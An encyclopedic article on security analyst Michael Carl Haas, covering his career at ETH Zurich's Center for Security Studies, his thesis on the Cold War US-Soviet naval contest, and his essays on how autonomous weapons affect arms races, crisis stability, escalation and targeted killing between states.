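# Michael Carl Haas: career and writings on air power and autonomous weapons

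## Education, posts and fields of research

Michael Carl Haas is a security analyst who worked at the Center for Security Studies (CSS), a think tank at the Swiss university ETH Zurich. He was there by November 2014 and co-edited the centre's yearbook in the spring of 2020. He wrote on air and missile power, advanced conventional (non-nuclear) weapons, and military crises between states. His doctoral thesis, at Kiel University in Germany, is on the rivalry between the American and Soviet navies in the Cold War. Publication databases mix him up with Michael Haas, an American political scientist born in 1938. The mistake is easy to make because Michael Carl Haas left his middle name off both his thesis and the yearbook.

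Haas's writing on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them, is of interest mainly because it asks how such weapons would affect the military balance between states. He called this question "underexplored" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), an essay published in The National Interest when moral and legal objections dominated the debate. More than three years later, Leys still found the strategic effects relatively unexamined in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018). Authors tend to say this about gaps they are about to fill, but the fact that both said it, years apart, suggests that the literature was thin and that Haas came to the subject early.

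### Education and posts

Haas studied political science at the University of Innsbruck in Austria from 2007 to 2011 and earned a Magister degree. He then spent a year at Aberystwyth University in Wales, where he took a master's degree in intelligence and strategic studies. These dates come from the curriculum vitae at the end of his doctoral thesis, Haas (2019), *Red Perimeter Defeated*. Before joining CSS, he also worked as a teaching assistant in Innsbruck's political science department and as a graduate research assistant at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. ICDS's *Biographies* (2019), a booklet on the speakers at a conference in Tallinn, lists both jobs without dates.

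According to the author note under the 2014 essay, Haas was then a researcher in the Global Security team at CSS. He began his doctorate at Kiel in 2015 and kept his job in Zurich. In 2017, when he and Fischer published a journal article on autonomous weapons and targeted killing, he was still a researcher in the same team and a doctoral student at Kiel's Institute for Security Policy. By October 2019 he had become a senior researcher.

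Haas submitted his doctoral thesis on 30 September 2019, though the Tallinn booklet, a month later, still described him as writing it. On 30 April 2020, CSS published its yearbook *Strategic Trends 2020*, by Haas, Larsen and colleagues (2020), which Haas edited with Oliver Thränert. He took his oral examination on 7 May, and the faculty approved the thesis for printing on 10 June. The available biographies do not give the dates he joined or left CSS, and none lists a post after 2020.

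The Tallinn conference was the 2019 Annual Baltic Conference on Defence, held by the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), an Estonian think tank. According to the programme, ICDS's *ABCD 2019* (2019), it was scheduled for 29 and 30 October, its theme was whether the West could win "the defence technology race", and the keynote speakers were the president of Estonia and the French armed forces minister. ICDS's *The State of Technology* (2019) lists Haas on a panel with NATO's chief scientist, Bryan Wells, the director of Carnegie Europe, Tomáš Valášek, and two specialists in technology policy, Martijn Rasser and André Loesekrug-Pietri. The organisers asked them, among other things, whether the West's military technological edge was eroding and what this meant for NATO's ability to deter an attack. Haas's answers cannot be cited because ICDS held the conference under the Chatham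 House Rule, which let guests use what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

### The Center for Security Studies

CSS does research, teaches and advises. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zürich* describes it as a centre of competence for Swiss and international security policy and as a bridge between academia and practice. Its researchers therefore write for both. The centre publishes its own series for officials and the interested public, including the monthly policy brief *CSS Analyses in Security Policy*, which members of its staff edit, and the annual *Strategic Trends*. The 2020 volume of *Strategic Trends* covers the rivalry between the United States and China in four chapters and 106 pages.

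Haas wrote both policy briefs and journal articles. Policy briefs have to set out a problem quickly for people who may need to act on it, and are edited in-house. Journal articles are longer, have to engage with earlier scholarship, and normally go to outside referees before they are accepted. He and Fischer thanked the anonymous reviewers of their 2017 article for suggestions that had much improved the manuscript. The contributor note to that article describes his pieces for *The National Interest*, *The Diplomat* and the *RUSI Journal* as "policy-focused". His thesis is his best-evidenced work, judged by length and depth of sourcing.

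### The doctoral thesis

Haas wrote his thesis part-time while working as a think-tank researcher, a balance he called "tenuous, but ultimately workable". Joachim Krause was his main supervisor. Andreas Wenger, his second supervisor, also protected the project inside CSS. In 2016 the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, awarded Haas a stipend for research on seapower, and that May he travelled to the United States to interview retired naval officers and leading naval analysts.

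Haas set out to explain how the US Navy kept its advantage in the North Atlantic from 1946 to 1981, and why the Soviet Union never found an effective way to hold American carriers and missile submarines at a distance. He argues that Western planners misread their opponent when they expected a "Third Battle of the Atlantic", in which Soviet submarines would hunt the convoys supplying Europe as German ones had in both world wars. The Soviet Navy's first task was to defend the homeland against nuclear attack from the sea. Cutting the shipping lanes came second or third, and Moscow never set aside enough forces for it.

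Because the Americans overrated the threat to shipping in the 1940s and 1950s, they put more effort into anti-submarine warfare than an accurate estimate would perhaps have allowed. They took an early lead in detecting submarines by sound and were early to use nuclear-powered submarines as hunters. The US Navy was already planning against Soviet nuclear-powered boats before they appeared. In the second phase, from 1961, the navy moved its share of nuclear deterrence from carriers to submarines, whose missiles gained range until the boats could stay beyond the reach of Soviet defences. Haas thinks this shift shaped the contest more than any deliberate countermeasure did. By the end of the period, the Soviet Navy was pulling back from the outer edge of its defence zone to its northern home waters.

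To study decisions the Soviets made in secret, Haas combined process tracing, which reconstructs a chain of decisions step by step, with two techniques of Cold War naval analysts. One is to infer what a navy wanted from the ships and weapons it built. The other is to read official statements and military debates closely, but Haas relied on earlier analysts' readings of the Russian material instead of doing his own. This limits his account of the Soviet side, and his interviews with American officers and analysts in the United States do not make up for it.

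He describes the American effort as a partial success. The carriers' defences against submarines adapted well, but their defences against aircraft and missiles adapted less well. Until 1983 the fleet had no ship carrying Aegis, the air defence system being developed to protect it. He concludes that the Soviet failure cannot settle whether a weaker navy can shut out a stronger one, and that the approach probably has much more potential than the Cold War record suggests.

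### Fields of research

Haas's description of his interests changed across three short biographical notes. In 2014 he named air and missile power, military innovation and the spread of advanced conventional weapons. In 2017 he kept the first and last of these but replaced innovation with "the management of future interstate military crises". By 2019 he had restored innovation, added naval forces to air forces, and narrowed his interest in advanced weapons to their effect on military stability, "e.g. autonomous systems". This was the first mention of autonomy in the notes, five years after the essay, and it was only an example. Haas came to autonomous weapons from the study of air power and arms competition, and he treated them as one more advanced weapon whose effects on a rivalry an analyst could try to work out.

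Haas's work gives good reason to count nuclear strategy among his fields, though none of the notes lists it. Nuclear weapons at sea are central to his thesis, in which he also faults Western analysts for never properly thinking through the role of tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for use in battle. In the National Interest essay, he worried most about autonomous weapons near nuclear forces.

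There is less evidence that the Asia-Pacific is one of his fields. It consists chiefly of the chapter on a possible war between the United States and China that he wrote with his CSS colleague Niklas Masuhr for *Strategic Trends 2020*. The 2014 essay also names the two countries as a pair that autonomous weapons might push into an arms race. But the thesis is about the Atlantic, and *Access for Allies?* (Zapfe and Haas, 2016) is about NATO, Russia and the Baltic states. He seems to specialise less in one region than in a military problem that occurs in several, which is how to get forces into an area that a well-armed opponent wants to keep them out of.

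### Basic concepts

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over a wide area in search of enemy radars and can detonate "without asking permission" when it finds one (The Wall Street Journal, 2018). A *remotely piloted aircraft* has nobody on board either, but a person steers it and fires its weapons over a data link. The Royal Air Force's Reaper is one such aircraft. The aircrew who fly it from a "cockpit" on the ground are the subject of the book reviewed in Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview*. The line between the two is not always sharp, since some guns that protect ships against incoming missiles can fire by themselves while an operator watches and can step in.

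*Targeted killing* is a state's deliberate killing of a particular person, chosen in advance, who is not in its custody. The best-known case is the American campaign against suspected terrorists. Haas and Fischer note that under President Obama, civilian staff at the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency had an outsized influence on how the campaign worked. Because the term describes a purpose rather than a technology, it applies whether the state uses a remotely piloted aircraft, a crewed one or a rifle.

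*Anti-access/area denial*, or A2/AD, is the use of long-range missiles, air defences and sensors to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or limit what they can do there. Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania, is the standard European example. An analysis from the US National Defense University lists mobile anti-ship missiles among its weapons and describes how Russia could cut the 65-kilometre strip of land that joins the Baltic states to Poland, then use such defences to stop NATO from reinforcing them. Hamans, Gouw and colleagues, in *Introduction*, want to extend the term beyond its narrow military meaning to include coercion and effects on politics and the economy. For the Soviet fleet, by contrast, Haas preferred "sea denial", an older, slightly narrower and, in his view, less controversial term.

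The remaining terms concern stability. In this literature, two states have a stable military relationship if neither has a reason to build more weapons or to shoot first, even if they detest each other.

*Arms-race stability* is the condition in which neither side is driven to keep expanding or modernising its forces in response to the other. The British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* upset this stability in 1906 by making battleships only a few years old nearly obsolete. Every navy that wanted to compete, including Britain's, then had to build ships like it.

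*Crisis stability* is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first when war seems near. The missile submarines in Haas's thesis illustrate it. Once Soviet forces could no longer find and reach them, a surprise attack on the United States could not have prevented retaliation, so it was less tempting. Bombers parked in the open on a few airfields reduce crisis stability, because their owner fears losing them on the ground and the opponent sees a chance to destroy them, which gives both a motive to act early.

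What happens after the first shots depends partly on *recallability*, the ability to call back or redirect a weapon after launch. Unlike a ballistic missile, a crewed bomber can turn back if politicians reach a settlement while it is in the air.

*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when conventional attacks unintentionally threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. China's DF-21 missile, an example Haas uses in the National Interest essay, has a nuclear version and two conventional ones, for targets on land and for ships, all operated by the same organisation. An American commander trying only to protect the fleet might hit nuclear missiles by mistake, and the Chinese leadership would then have to decide, quickly and with poor information, whether an attack on its nuclear deterrent had begun.

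## Autonomous weapons and military stability: the National Interest essay

Haas's case for taking autonomy seriously starts with the difficulty of air strikes deep inside well-defended territory. He thought uncrewed aircraft had the most to offer on these missions because little else could survive them. But human control is also hardest to maintain on these missions, because the defender will probably disrupt the data link and the transmissions needed for control can give away the aircraft's position. An air force that wants the full benefit of the aircraft therefore has to let it make more decisions alone.

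Haas thought the US Navy was avoiding this choice. After flying the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet, the Navy was downgrading the programme to an aircraft that could not fill the role originally planned. He expected the Air Force's "optionally manned" long-range bomber to raise the same dilemma whenever it flew without a crew.

The National Interest, an American foreign-policy magazine, published Haas's essay *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Military's Smartest Toys?* on 20 November 2014. Haas accepted that the moral and legal questions mattered, but he complained that they dominated the debate and that many activists preferred "righteous indignation" to detached analysis. He expected governments to decide on practical grounds, by asking whether the military advantages justified the risks. If autonomous weapons harmed stability, even officials unmoved by moral arguments would have a reason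 to hesitate.

He also denied that the subject was science fiction. The Soviet Granit anti-ship missile, which finds its targets using instructions loaded before launch, had been in service for decades. Three years later, Altmann and Sauer (2017) wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomous weapons were "not yet operational", but they reserved the term for systems that could operate for long periods in open, unpredictable surroundings. Most of Haas's argument is about such aircraft, so the difference in definitions barely affects it.

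### Arms races

Haas argued that if autonomous weapons proved much better than human-controlled ones, advanced armed forces would struggle to do without them, whatever their misgivings. A state might adopt them to gain an edge, because it feared a rival would adopt them first, or after seeing them win on the battlefield. Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, reasoned similarly in 2016. According to Altmann and Sauer, he said the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events moved too fast for humans to react, then conceded that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines".

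Haas turned to air combat for evidence that the advantage could be large. Michael Byrnes, a US Air Force captain, had imagined a robot fighter called the FQ-X in *Nightfall* (Byrnes, 2014). The Week's *This laser-armed drone could blow fighter jets out of the sky* describes him as an experienced drone pilot. Byrnes reasoned that a human needs 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to something simple, while a computer can make millions of corrections in that time. The FQ-X could also turn harder because it had no pilot to protect. It would close in and destroy an engine with two cannon rounds costing $20, compared with about $300,000 for a short-range missile.

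Haas quoted Byrnes's conclusion that one such aircraft, with a few hundred rounds and enough fuel, could "wipe out an entire fleet". He left out the condition at the start of Byrnes's sentence, that the machine must be accurate enough to make every round a "golden BB", the lucky shot that brings down an aircraft. Haas did add a caution of his own, writing that if such visions were even partly accurate, the best air forces could become outmoded, much as HMS *Dreadnought* had outmoded older battleships.

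Haas thought competition might be only moderate once most advanced forces had a basic autonomous capability, and he did not expect a worldwide scramble. He saw the danger in particular rivalries where one side got ahead and the two then needed several rounds of catching up before the balance settled at a higher level. He thought this would be worst between rivals rich enough to keep competing, and he named the United States and China.

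Haas thought the most likely course was a "gradual slide towards autonomy", with crewed, remotely controlled, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems coexisting for decades and nothing becoming obsolete overnight. His clearest account of an arms race describes a faster change, which he considered less likely. He found the effects of the slower process "difficult to fathom", but expected some potential for instability to remain.

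Altmann and Sauer were more certain, calling autonomous weapons "bound to foment an arms race". They stressed how easily the technology could spread, since civilian firms develop much of it and anyone who steals the software can copy it. Leys disagreed about the most capable systems, which he thought were too complex for all but the most advanced militaries to build soon. Haas's argument about a race between the United States and China holds either way, because both countries have advanced militaries.

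### Crises

Haas wrote that autonomous weapons could give states a new reason to strike first, although at first sight they do not. An autonomous aircraft sitting at its base is no more tempting a target than a similar one with a pilot. But if it becomes far harder to find and defeat once it starts acting autonomously, the opponent has a reason to destroy it before then. Its owner knows this and may activate it early, and the opponent may respond by activating its own.

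A simple game shows how this spiral works. States A and B both have autonomous aircraft, and each must decide whether to wait or activate them. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Haas. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first.

| | B waits | B activates |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A activates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both wait, the crisis passes and each gets 4. If only A activates, it gets 3, because its aircraft are safe but the crisis is worse. B gets 0, because its inactive aircraft are exposed to attack. If both activate, neither is exposed, but the crisis is more dangerous and each gets 2.

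Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B will activate. Waiting is then worth 3.2 to A on average and activating 2.8, so A waits. A then detects unusual activity at B's airfields and raises its estimate to 40 per cent. Waiting is now worth only 2.4 and activating 2.6, so A activates. B would get 0 by waiting and 2 by activating, so it activates too. Each ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had waited, although neither wanted a fight. With these numbers, a state activates if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above one in three.

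Haas did not explain how one side would know that the other had activated its weapons. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical from outside, since the difference could be a single software setting. If so, one side cannot easily reassure the other by waiting to activate its weapons, because the other may be unable to tell that it is waiting.

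Haas offered two reasons why the danger might be smaller. One is that the specific weaknesses that invite an early attack, such as relying on a few exposed centres to program the aircraft before each mission, are not inherent in autonomous weapons. Designers can in principle avoid them. In the game, if better protection raises a state's result from 0 to 2.5 when it waits and the other activates, waiting becomes the better choice whatever the other side does, and the spiral never starts.

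The other reason comes from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote of "a threat that leaves something to chance". If neither side fully controls its weapons, both may behave more carefully for fear of a war that neither chose. Suppose each activation in the original game adds a risk of accidental war that lowers each side's payoff by one point. A state then activates only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

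Haas thought that once states used autonomous weapons during a crisis, for instance on patrol, the software would become a kind of extra participant, tightly bound by its instructions, and that the opponent might fear it separately from the government that had sent it. He admitted that people could have said the same of Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force of the Cold War, which sometimes escaped effective political supervision. He also expected states to be more willing to shoot at uncrewed aircraft, and thought an attacker who expected to get away with it might start a war by miscalculation.

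Haas considered how a machine might affect a human opponent but not how two opposing machines might affect each other, which is central to Altmann and Sauer's argument. They describe rival swarms deployed close together, whose software must react to signs of attack in a split second. One swarm might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and open fire, and the other would respond before any human could check. During the Cold War, people had time to recognise false alarms of nuclear attack. Altmann and Sauer's closest modern parallel is the "flash crash" of 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped send American share prices tumbling. Automatic safeguards halted that trading, but two hostile armed forces have no common authority to impose such safeguards.

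### Escalation

Haas's main concern once fighting begins is whether leaders can still stop an attack they have ordered. Over friendly or undefended territory, an autonomous aircraft is as easy to call back as a crewed one. Inside a defended zone, where it faces jamming and cyberattack, he thinks it might be out of contact, at least intermittently, for twelve hours or more, depending on how long it can fly without refuelling. If two governments agreed to a ceasefire three hours into such a flight, they might be unable to prevent an attack seven hours later.

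He acknowledged that submarines already pose a similar risk, citing HMS *Conqueror*'s sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* in the 1982 Falklands War. Submarines, however, do not operate over the enemy's home territory. Leys later built a scenario around the same problem at sea. China has destroyed the satellites that link American autonomous submersibles to their commanders, and the submersibles sink a Chinese cruiser after a ceasefire. Washington has to admit that it cannot call them off, and China breaks off the talks.

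An aircraft out of contact also has to identify targets on its own by comparing what its sensors detect with information loaded before the mission. Haas expected defenders to exploit this. They could move weapons next to dams or nuclear power stations, disguise them as something the aircraft is not allowed to attack, set out decoys, or even make protected sites look like military ones.

Later research supports him on this point. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, a 2025 critique of autonomous combat aircraft by Browne, Harp and two other US Air Force officers, collects cases of simple tricks defeating AI. Small stickers made one system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign with more than 90 per cent confidence. Subtle interference made other systems misidentify military vehicles in radar images up to 64 per cent of the time. US Marines got past a Pentagon surveillance system by hiding in a cardboard box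 and pretending to be trees.

Deception is most dangerous near nuclear weapons. Haas thought an aircraft might be able to tell China's nuclear DF-21 missiles from conventional ones only with reliable, up-to-date intelligence on which units held which version, and that fateful mistakes would be possible even then. A pilot would face the same difficulty, but autonomy makes it worse, mainly because nobody may be able to stop the attack when better information arrives.

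An attack can also cause alarm without hitting a nuclear missile. Burgess Laird, in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), imagines NATO sending autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel a Russian invasion force from the Baltic states. Russia's nuclear forces rely on the same networks, so Moscow might think NATO was trying to disarm it, and might use its nuclear weapons while it still could. Haas had warned, more briefly, that "patterns of damage" could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces.

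### Restraint or a ban

Haas did not call for a ban. He wrote that none of these dangers was new or unique to autonomous weapons, and he noted that advocates might argue that such weapons improve stability, for instance by strengthening deterrence. He urged policymakers not to give in to pressure from either these advocates or activists "in search of the next class of weapons to ban". But he wanted the burden of proof to lie with the proponents, "especially where nuclear weapons come into play", and mutual restraint to "be explored as a serious option". At the very least, he wanted much more study before experimental aircraft became operational. He did not specify what would count as proof or what the restraint would involve.

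Altmann and Sauer went further and called for a legally binding ban on deploying and using autonomous weapons. They also considered an option closer to Haas's mutual restraint, in which the leading powers would limit encounters between their autonomous systems or rule out nuclear weapons as targets. They rejected it partly because states would not agree to lose so much military capability. But a complete ban would take away even more, so this objection applies at least as strongly to their own proposal. Their stronger argument is that such limits would leave the legal and ethical problems unsolved.

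A ban would also be hard to verify, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a weapon is autonomous, and no state would let them examine its weapons' software. Altmann and Sauer propose sealed recorders, or "glass boxes", that would store the data passing between each weapon and its operators. Investigators could examine these records after a suspected violation.

Leys was less pessimistic about some crises, suggesting that autonomous patrols might make confrontations more frequent but less dangerous, since a destroyed machine leaves no grieving family to demand revenge. Leaders could also use the possibility of a malfunction as an excuse to back down. Neither Leys's article, which has 76 notes, nor Altmann and Sauer's, which has 65, cites Haas, although both cover much of the same ground. Where they agree with him, they lend his argument only modest support, because all three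 works apply Cold War ideas about stability to weapons that had little or no combat record.

### Autonomous combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, for uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, now allows a partial test of Haas's expectations. The Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril in June 2026. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026), the Air Force plans to buy more than 150 of the jets by the end of the decade and eventually to field about 1,000. D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) reports that an F-22 pilot first took control of one in flight in early October. So far this looks like the gradual slide that Haas thought most likely, with crewed and semi-autonomous aircraft working side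 by side.

The Air Force still requires a human to make the decision to fire. In July 2026 Anduril's aircraft launched its first missile, an inert one aimed at a simulated target beyond the line of sight, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The U.S. Air Force wrote in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons". A general added that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". Because a human decides to fire and the machine handles the steps that follow, the aircraft is not an autonomous weapon as Haas and most later writers use the term.

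Haas's dilemma about data links has proved real. Browne and colleagues recount that in early 2023 Air Force leaders wanted these aircraft to operate "untethered" where an enemy was jamming communications. By late 2024 they wanted tight control from nearby aircraft, and a CCA that lost contact would return to base by default. This default addresses Haas's worry about recall but, as he predicted, takes the aircraft out of the fight just when independence would be most useful. Tight control also gives the enemy a reason to concentrate on the crewed aircraft, since shooting one down could take several CCAs out of the battle.

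The unbeatable robot fighter that Byrnes envisioned is still some way off. Browne and colleagues call tactical autonomy unrealistic in the near term. One of Browne's three co-authors, Lieutenant Colonel Michael W. Byrnes, is very probably the captain who wrote *Nightfall*. They note that when an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight in 2020, it had perfect information about its opponent's position and speed, which it would not have in combat. The technology has advanced since their article appeared in the summer of 2025. By September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems routinely flew mock dogfights within visual range, and the Pentagon's research agency was turning to combat at longer distances.

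There is also pressure to give the machines more to do. In December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that the mental load on operators was already "literally overwhelming". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, lists this among the problems that the Air Force must address before it can field the aircraft operationally. One remedy would be to have pilots make fewer decisions, which would continue the slide towards autonomy. The programme cannot provide evidence of whether the activation spiral would occur until the aircraft enter service. Because it is American, it also cannot provide evidence of whether China is accepting the same limits, which matters a great deal to Haas's argument about arms races.

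The evidence on attacks against uncrewed aircraft comes from remotely controlled drones. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk in 2019, and a Russian fighter harassed and hit a Reaper over the Black Sea in 2023. An analysis on The Forge, an Australian defence site, argues that both incidents happened partly because the drones had no crew, which fits Haas's expectation that states would be more willing to attack uncrewed aircraft. The same analysis reports wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg in which players retaliated less strongly for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. That would make each attack less dangerous, but an attacker could still misjudge by counting on a mild response. After Iran destroyed the Global Hawk, President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due.

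## Autonomous weapons and targeted killing: the 2017 article with Sophie-Charlotte Fischer

Three years after the National Interest essay, Haas returned to autonomous weapons with a narrower question. He and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, a doctoral candidate at CSS, asked whether such weapons would lead states to use targeted killing outside the fight against terrorism, including against each other. Their 26-page article, *The evolution of targeted killing practices*, appeared in the journal Contemporary Security Policy in 2017.

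Haas and Fischer argue that the military theory of advanced Western states already favours attacks on enemy leaders, and that autonomous aircraft would add new means of carrying them out. This combination "may be conducive" to targeted killings outside counter-terrorism, including in conflicts between states, which could further weaken long-standing norms on the use of force. Haas and Fischer think international regulation is unlikely to prevent this. Political and military leaders who insist on central control of operations may reduce the danger but cannot remove it.

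### The special issue

The article appeared in a special issue on whether changes in targeted killing were altering the international order. Martin Senn, of the Innsbruck department where Haas had studied, and Jodok Troy of Stanford wrote the introduction and gave Haas and Fischer extensive feedback. Senn and Troy's *The transformation of targeted killing and international order* (2017) describes three changes since about 2000. States killed selected people more often, drones made this less risky for the attacker, and governments began to admit it. Israel first acknowledged the targeted killing of a terrorist suspect in November 2000, and the United States acknowledged its first drone strike outside an official war zone in 2002.

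Senn and Troy treat international order as both a pattern of behaviour and the norms and rules behind it. Violence can uphold the rules, as when a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. It can also change them, especially if governments successfully argue that they were entitled to use it. New weapons and military ideas can start such changes, and Haas and Fischer's article addresses this possibility. Other contributors examined how American officials had reinterpreted the protection of civilians and how Human Rights Watch had resisted a norm permitting targeted killing.

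Fischer studied arms control and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and she had co-written a handbook chapter on regulating autonomous weapons. Her expertise covered the details of mutual restraint, which were the weakest part of the 2014 essay.

### Leaders as targets

The best-known theory of attacking leaders from the air comes from John Warden, a US Air Force colonel who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. Warden pictured an enemy state as five concentric rings, with the leadership at the centre. Around it are the essentials that keep a state running, such as electricity and fuel, then infrastructure, then the population and, on the outside, the forces in the field. An army has to fight its way in from the edge, but Warden thought aircraft could fly over the outer ring and strike the centre directly. He thought a state would give in or become unable to fight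 if its leaders died or could no longer communicate with their forces.

Senn and Troy describe a related idea, "effects-based operations", in which planners see the enemy as a network that will weaken or collapse if they remove its central nodes. Haas and Fischer thought President Obama's campaign against suspected terrorists was "very much in line" with such thinking, even though civilians had so much influence over it. This makes their prediction more plausible, because Warden designed his theory for wars against states, and a government that used it that way would be returning to its original purpose.

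Not all Western officers accepted these ideas. In 2008 General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, told his staff to stop using effects-based operations, partly because he thought war was too unpredictable for this approach.

The political scientist Robert Pape had raised a more basic objection in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He argued that leaders are hard to find and kill, and that a successor may be just as determined to fight. He thought bombing forces a government to concede when it defeats the government's military strategy, so that further fighting cannot achieve the government's aims. Autonomous aircraft might make leaders easier to kill, but they would not make successors less determined.

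### Whether killing leaders works

Most of the statistical evidence on killing leaders concerns terrorists and insurgents. Senn and Troy list Patrick Johnston and Bryan Price among the scholars who think such killings are effective, and Jenna Jordan among those who disagree.

Johnston compared successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders, across 118 cases in 90 campaigns. Luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds, so the two sets of campaigns should otherwise be fairly similar. He found that governments were more likely to win, and violence was more likely to fall, after a successful attempt. Price studied 207 terrorist groups and found that those that lost a leader were more likely to collapse. The effect was strongest in a group's first years and had largely disappeared after about twenty.

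Jordan examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 and found that removing the leader often did not help, particularly against groups that were large, old or religious. Her comparison could mislead if governments tend to target the leaders of the most durable groups, because those groups would outlast others whether or not the killings harmed them. Johnston's comparison largely avoids this problem.

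Price and Jordan agree that older groups survive targeted killings better. States usually have ministries, deputies and rules of succession, so they resemble the groups that survive and would probably be hard to defeat this way. But Haas and Fischer's argument holds even if the killings fail, as long as governments think they might work, or want revenge or a few hours of confusion at the start of a war.

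### Killings between states

States killed each other's commanders long before anyone could build an autonomous aircraft. American fighter pilots shot down the plane carrying Admiral Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's fleet, in 1943. In 2003 the United States opened its invasion of Iraq by attacking a site outside Baghdad with stealth aircraft and cruise missiles because it believed Saddam Hussein was there. The aircraft reached the target without trouble, but the intelligence was wrong and Saddam was elsewhere.

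Targeted killing continued after Haas and Fischer published their 2017 article. *Article 51 self defence against individuals* describes how Ukrainian forces systematically targeted senior Russian officers using American intelligence. It also discusses the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in 2020. The drone was remotely piloted and flew over Baghdad, where nobody was trying to shoot it down.

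In June 2025 Israel began an air campaign against Iran, a much better-defended country. In the first hours it killed the chief of the Iranian general staff, Mohammad Bagheri, and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Hossein Salami. Israel relied mainly on crewed fighters, while its agents launched small drones from inside Iran against air defences and missile launchers. Iran quickly replaced the dead commanders and kept firing missiles. Within days Israel also killed Ali Shadmani, who had just taken over a senior wartime command from another commander Israel had killed.

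In Russia, the killers used simpler weapons. A car bomb killed Lieutenant General Yaroslav Moskalik near Moscow in April 2025, and another killed Lieutenant General Fanil Sarvarov in Moscow that December. Russian officials blamed Ukraine for Moskalik's death and suspected its involvement in Sarvarov's.

The most important case was the air strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in Tehran on 28 February 2026, at the start of a joint American and Israeli campaign. Iran's clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him, and the war went on, much as Pape would have expected.

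There is no public evidence that an autonomous weapon carried out any of these killings, though outsiders would find it hard to tell. Heller (2023) notes that a person normally supervises the missions of the Lancet and the Punisher, two attack drones from the war in Ukraine, so it is unclear whether anyone has used them fully autonomously. But the bombs under cars can be explained without autonomous weapons, and Israel had both crewed aircraft and agents on the ground.

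The spread that Haas and Fischer feared has therefore happened without the weapons they thought might cause it. This suggests that they overestimated how much depended on autonomy, though it does not refute them, since they did not write that autonomy was the only route. Governments willing to kill a foreign commander have found other ways, and good intelligence seems to have mattered more than the type of aircraft. Autonomy could still make a difference against a country such as China, whose air defences Israel's methods might not overcome, or for an attacker with no network of agents.

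It could also help with the search. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, cite Haas and Fischer when noting that machines can process amounts of information that might overwhelm a person. Software that sifts images and intercepted calls could locate a general for a human pilot to attack. Autonomous aircraft have a harder task, because they must also recognise the right person when they arrive. Bode and Huelss point out that machines are poor at interpreting complex social situations, and that developers had tested many systems in "clean" scenarios with no civilians present.

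### Effects on norms

Senn and Troy explain that international law permits killing an enemy commander during an armed conflict if the attacker does not use treacherous means. The norm against killing state leaders is most at risk. In fifteenth- and sixteenth-century Europe, people widely accepted such killings as legitimate. Opinion changed as the system of sovereign states took shape, partly from moral revulsion at methods such as poisoning and partly from fear of the disorder that followed a ruler's death.

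States still occasionally tried to kill foreign leaders, but they worked hard to hide it. Their openness about such killings is therefore a rough measure of whether the norm is weakening. A government that conceals a killing implicitly accepts that others will condemn it. Announcing the killing means the government expects to get away with it or thinks it can justify it. The United States announced Soleimani's death, Israel announced those of the Iranian commanders, and the leaders of both countries announced Khamenei's. Khamenei's killing damages the norm most, though the case is not entirely clear-cut, because he was commander-in-chief of Iran's armed forces as well as head of state and the attackers could present him as a military target.

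Bode and Huelss name Haas and Fischer's article as one of the few works in international relations to deal with autonomous weapons, but they explain changes in norms differently. For Haas and Fischer, states damage norms when they use new weapons to kill people they would previously have left alone. Bode and Huelss think norms can begin to shift much earlier, while armed forces are still developing and testing the weapons and training people to use them.

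Haas and Fischer distinguish between fundamental norms, such as human rights, and procedural norms, which are an organisation's standards for doing its job well. An air force may adopt a weapon because it is fast and keeps its own people safe. As the practice becomes routine, the public may come to think that what is efficient is also right. American drone strikes are their main example. In a 2013 poll, 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets considered a threat to the United States, although the campaign's legality was disputed.

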